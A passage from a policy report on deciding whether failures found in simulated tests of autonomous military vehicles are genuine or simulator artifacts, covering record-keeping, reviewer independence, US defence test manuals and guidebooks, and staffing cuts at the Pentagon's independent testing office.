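| Random seeds, time step, solver settings and the computer that ran the test | Numerical settings and computing load can change the result |
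| The disturbances, and traces of the messages between components with their arrival times | Seeds alone cannot reproduce a run if the simulator is not deterministic |
| Every re-run, including the clean ones | One failure in 6 runs is very different evidence from one in 60 |
| The verdict, the reason for it, the evidence and the name of the person who gave it | A later measurement may contradict the reason |
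| The evidence that would change the verdict | New data can then reopen the right cases |

Full camera and lidar recordings take up a lot of space. A team could keep them for each candidate failure and a few clean re-runs of the same scenario, and store only messages and settings for all other runs.

Unlike Perkin-Elmer's quality inspectors, the reviewer should not report to anyone whose schedule or payment depends on the verdict. The reviewer also needs the power to reopen a case and enough access to the contractor's tools to repeat the run.

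Reviewers should form their own view before they read the first engineer's explanation. If two people each miss 20% of wrong dismissals and work independently, they will both miss only 4%. If the second person reads a persuasive explanation first, the share that both miss could be much closer to 20%. Few teams can investigate every case twice, so second investigations are best reserved for severe failures and for verdicts that close a large group of cases at once.

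### What US guidance says about artifacts

US defence guidance covers parts of this procedure. Manual 5000.102 requires program managers to track all limitations and deficiencies of their simulations, and validation plans must include a version control plan. Under the manual, test organizations are also to seek contracts that give the government access to the contractor's simulation tools, results and experts. For programs on its oversight list, the Pentagon's independent testing office (the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) reviews the validation reports and analyses the simulation results itself.

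The manual also distinguishes random errors, which shrink as testers collect more samples, from systematic errors, which do not. Reports must estimate both. The systematic estimate is more useful for triage, because a brake model that is always half a second late will produce the same false collision however many times the test is run. A team could use the systematic estimate to set the spread of the simulator's error when calculating the chance that a candidate failure is genuine.

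Manual 5000.102 deals with whether a simulation is acceptable for a stated use, but it has no rule for deciding whether a particular failure is an artifact. It covers only simulations that help produce official results in place of live data needed for operational or live-fire tests, so it may not apply when a contractor runs a failure search during development just to find bugs.

The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, requires teams testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems to record the issues they discover, document unexpected behaviour, and track the hardware and software versions of test environments that mix real and simulated elements. The manual calls for as much test automation as possible. It also includes negative testing, in which testers deliberately feed software invalid inputs. This supports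 studying a system's response even when a simulator fault triggered it.

Manual 5000.101 has no rule for suspected artifacts either. For the analysis of results, it refers testers to Instruction 5000.98 and a manual on software testing. It also excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so a supply vehicle whose planner was trained by reinforcement learning might fall outside the manual written for autonomous systems.

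The two guidebooks from 2025 are advisory. The Department of Defense guidebook on modeling and simulation, from May, states that it does not prescribe any method as standard or preferred. The guidebook calls for a record of experts' judgements and the basis for them when they judge a simulation without live data, which is close to recording the reason for a verdict. It also suggests changing a simulation's inputs slightly and checking that the outputs change only slightly and predictably. This check would catch many numerical blow-ups, but a tester who relied on it alone would also dismiss genuine failures that occur only in a narrow range of conditions.

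The same guidebook recommends comparing simulated and live results statistically, and notes that larger samples make differences easier to detect. A simulator can therefore pass simply because there were few live runs. It can also pass and still be wrong in the rare conditions that a failure search finds, because the comparison often concerns averages or overall spread.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) warns that AI models can be sensitive to small changes in input, and that this is one reason testers cannot easily generalize from particular tests. It devotes about two pages to simulation for machine learning and leaves more detail on how to validate and accredit data and models to future releases.

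Both manuals appear to be still in force. The Department of War (formerly Defense) lists them without amendments in *DoW Manuals & Publications*, whose most recent entry dates from July 2026. The Defense Acquisition University's *Policies and Guides Change Log* shows no replacement for Instruction 5000.98 up to April 2026. However, the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of 2026, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, that includes status updates from March 2026.

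A Department of Defense instruction on validating simulations already calls for a digital guide to recommended practices. That guide could include a standard of proof for dismissing failures as simulator artifacts, so a new manual may not be needed.

### Who has the staff to check

Program offices and the military services' test agencies, which accredit simulations for operational tests, do most of the work. The independent testing office is supposed to provide an outside check, but it has lost many of its staff since a reorganization in May 2025.

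The figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) puts the starting figure at 126. The land warfare area, which would presumably handle an army supply vehicle, fell from 19 posts to 4, then rose to 5. The order also ended most contract support, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put at 100 to 200 people.

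The office also oversees fewer programs, 173 in fiscal 2025, down from 265 a year earlier. By GAO's figures, that is about four programs per civilian post after the partial recovery, up from three before the cuts. The ratio understates the change because the office kept it down partly by removing programs from its list, although some had finished testing or ended.

A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem than a lack of staff. Staff told GAO that they had to oversee programs in unfamiliar areas, and Defense News reports particular gaps in electronic warfare. Someone without that background would struggle to judge whether jamming or spoofing could reproduce a jump in a vehicle's measured position. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted the office's access to test data for about two months, and without the data nobody can re-run a dismissed failure.

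Some systems may get no review from the office. As of February 2026, it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 active programs in the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying new equipment. GAO reports a higher risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but does not identify a case of this happening.

Outsiders now have less information too. Terrill (2026) writes in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* that the office has removed all its public reports from its website and that two members of Congress have objected.
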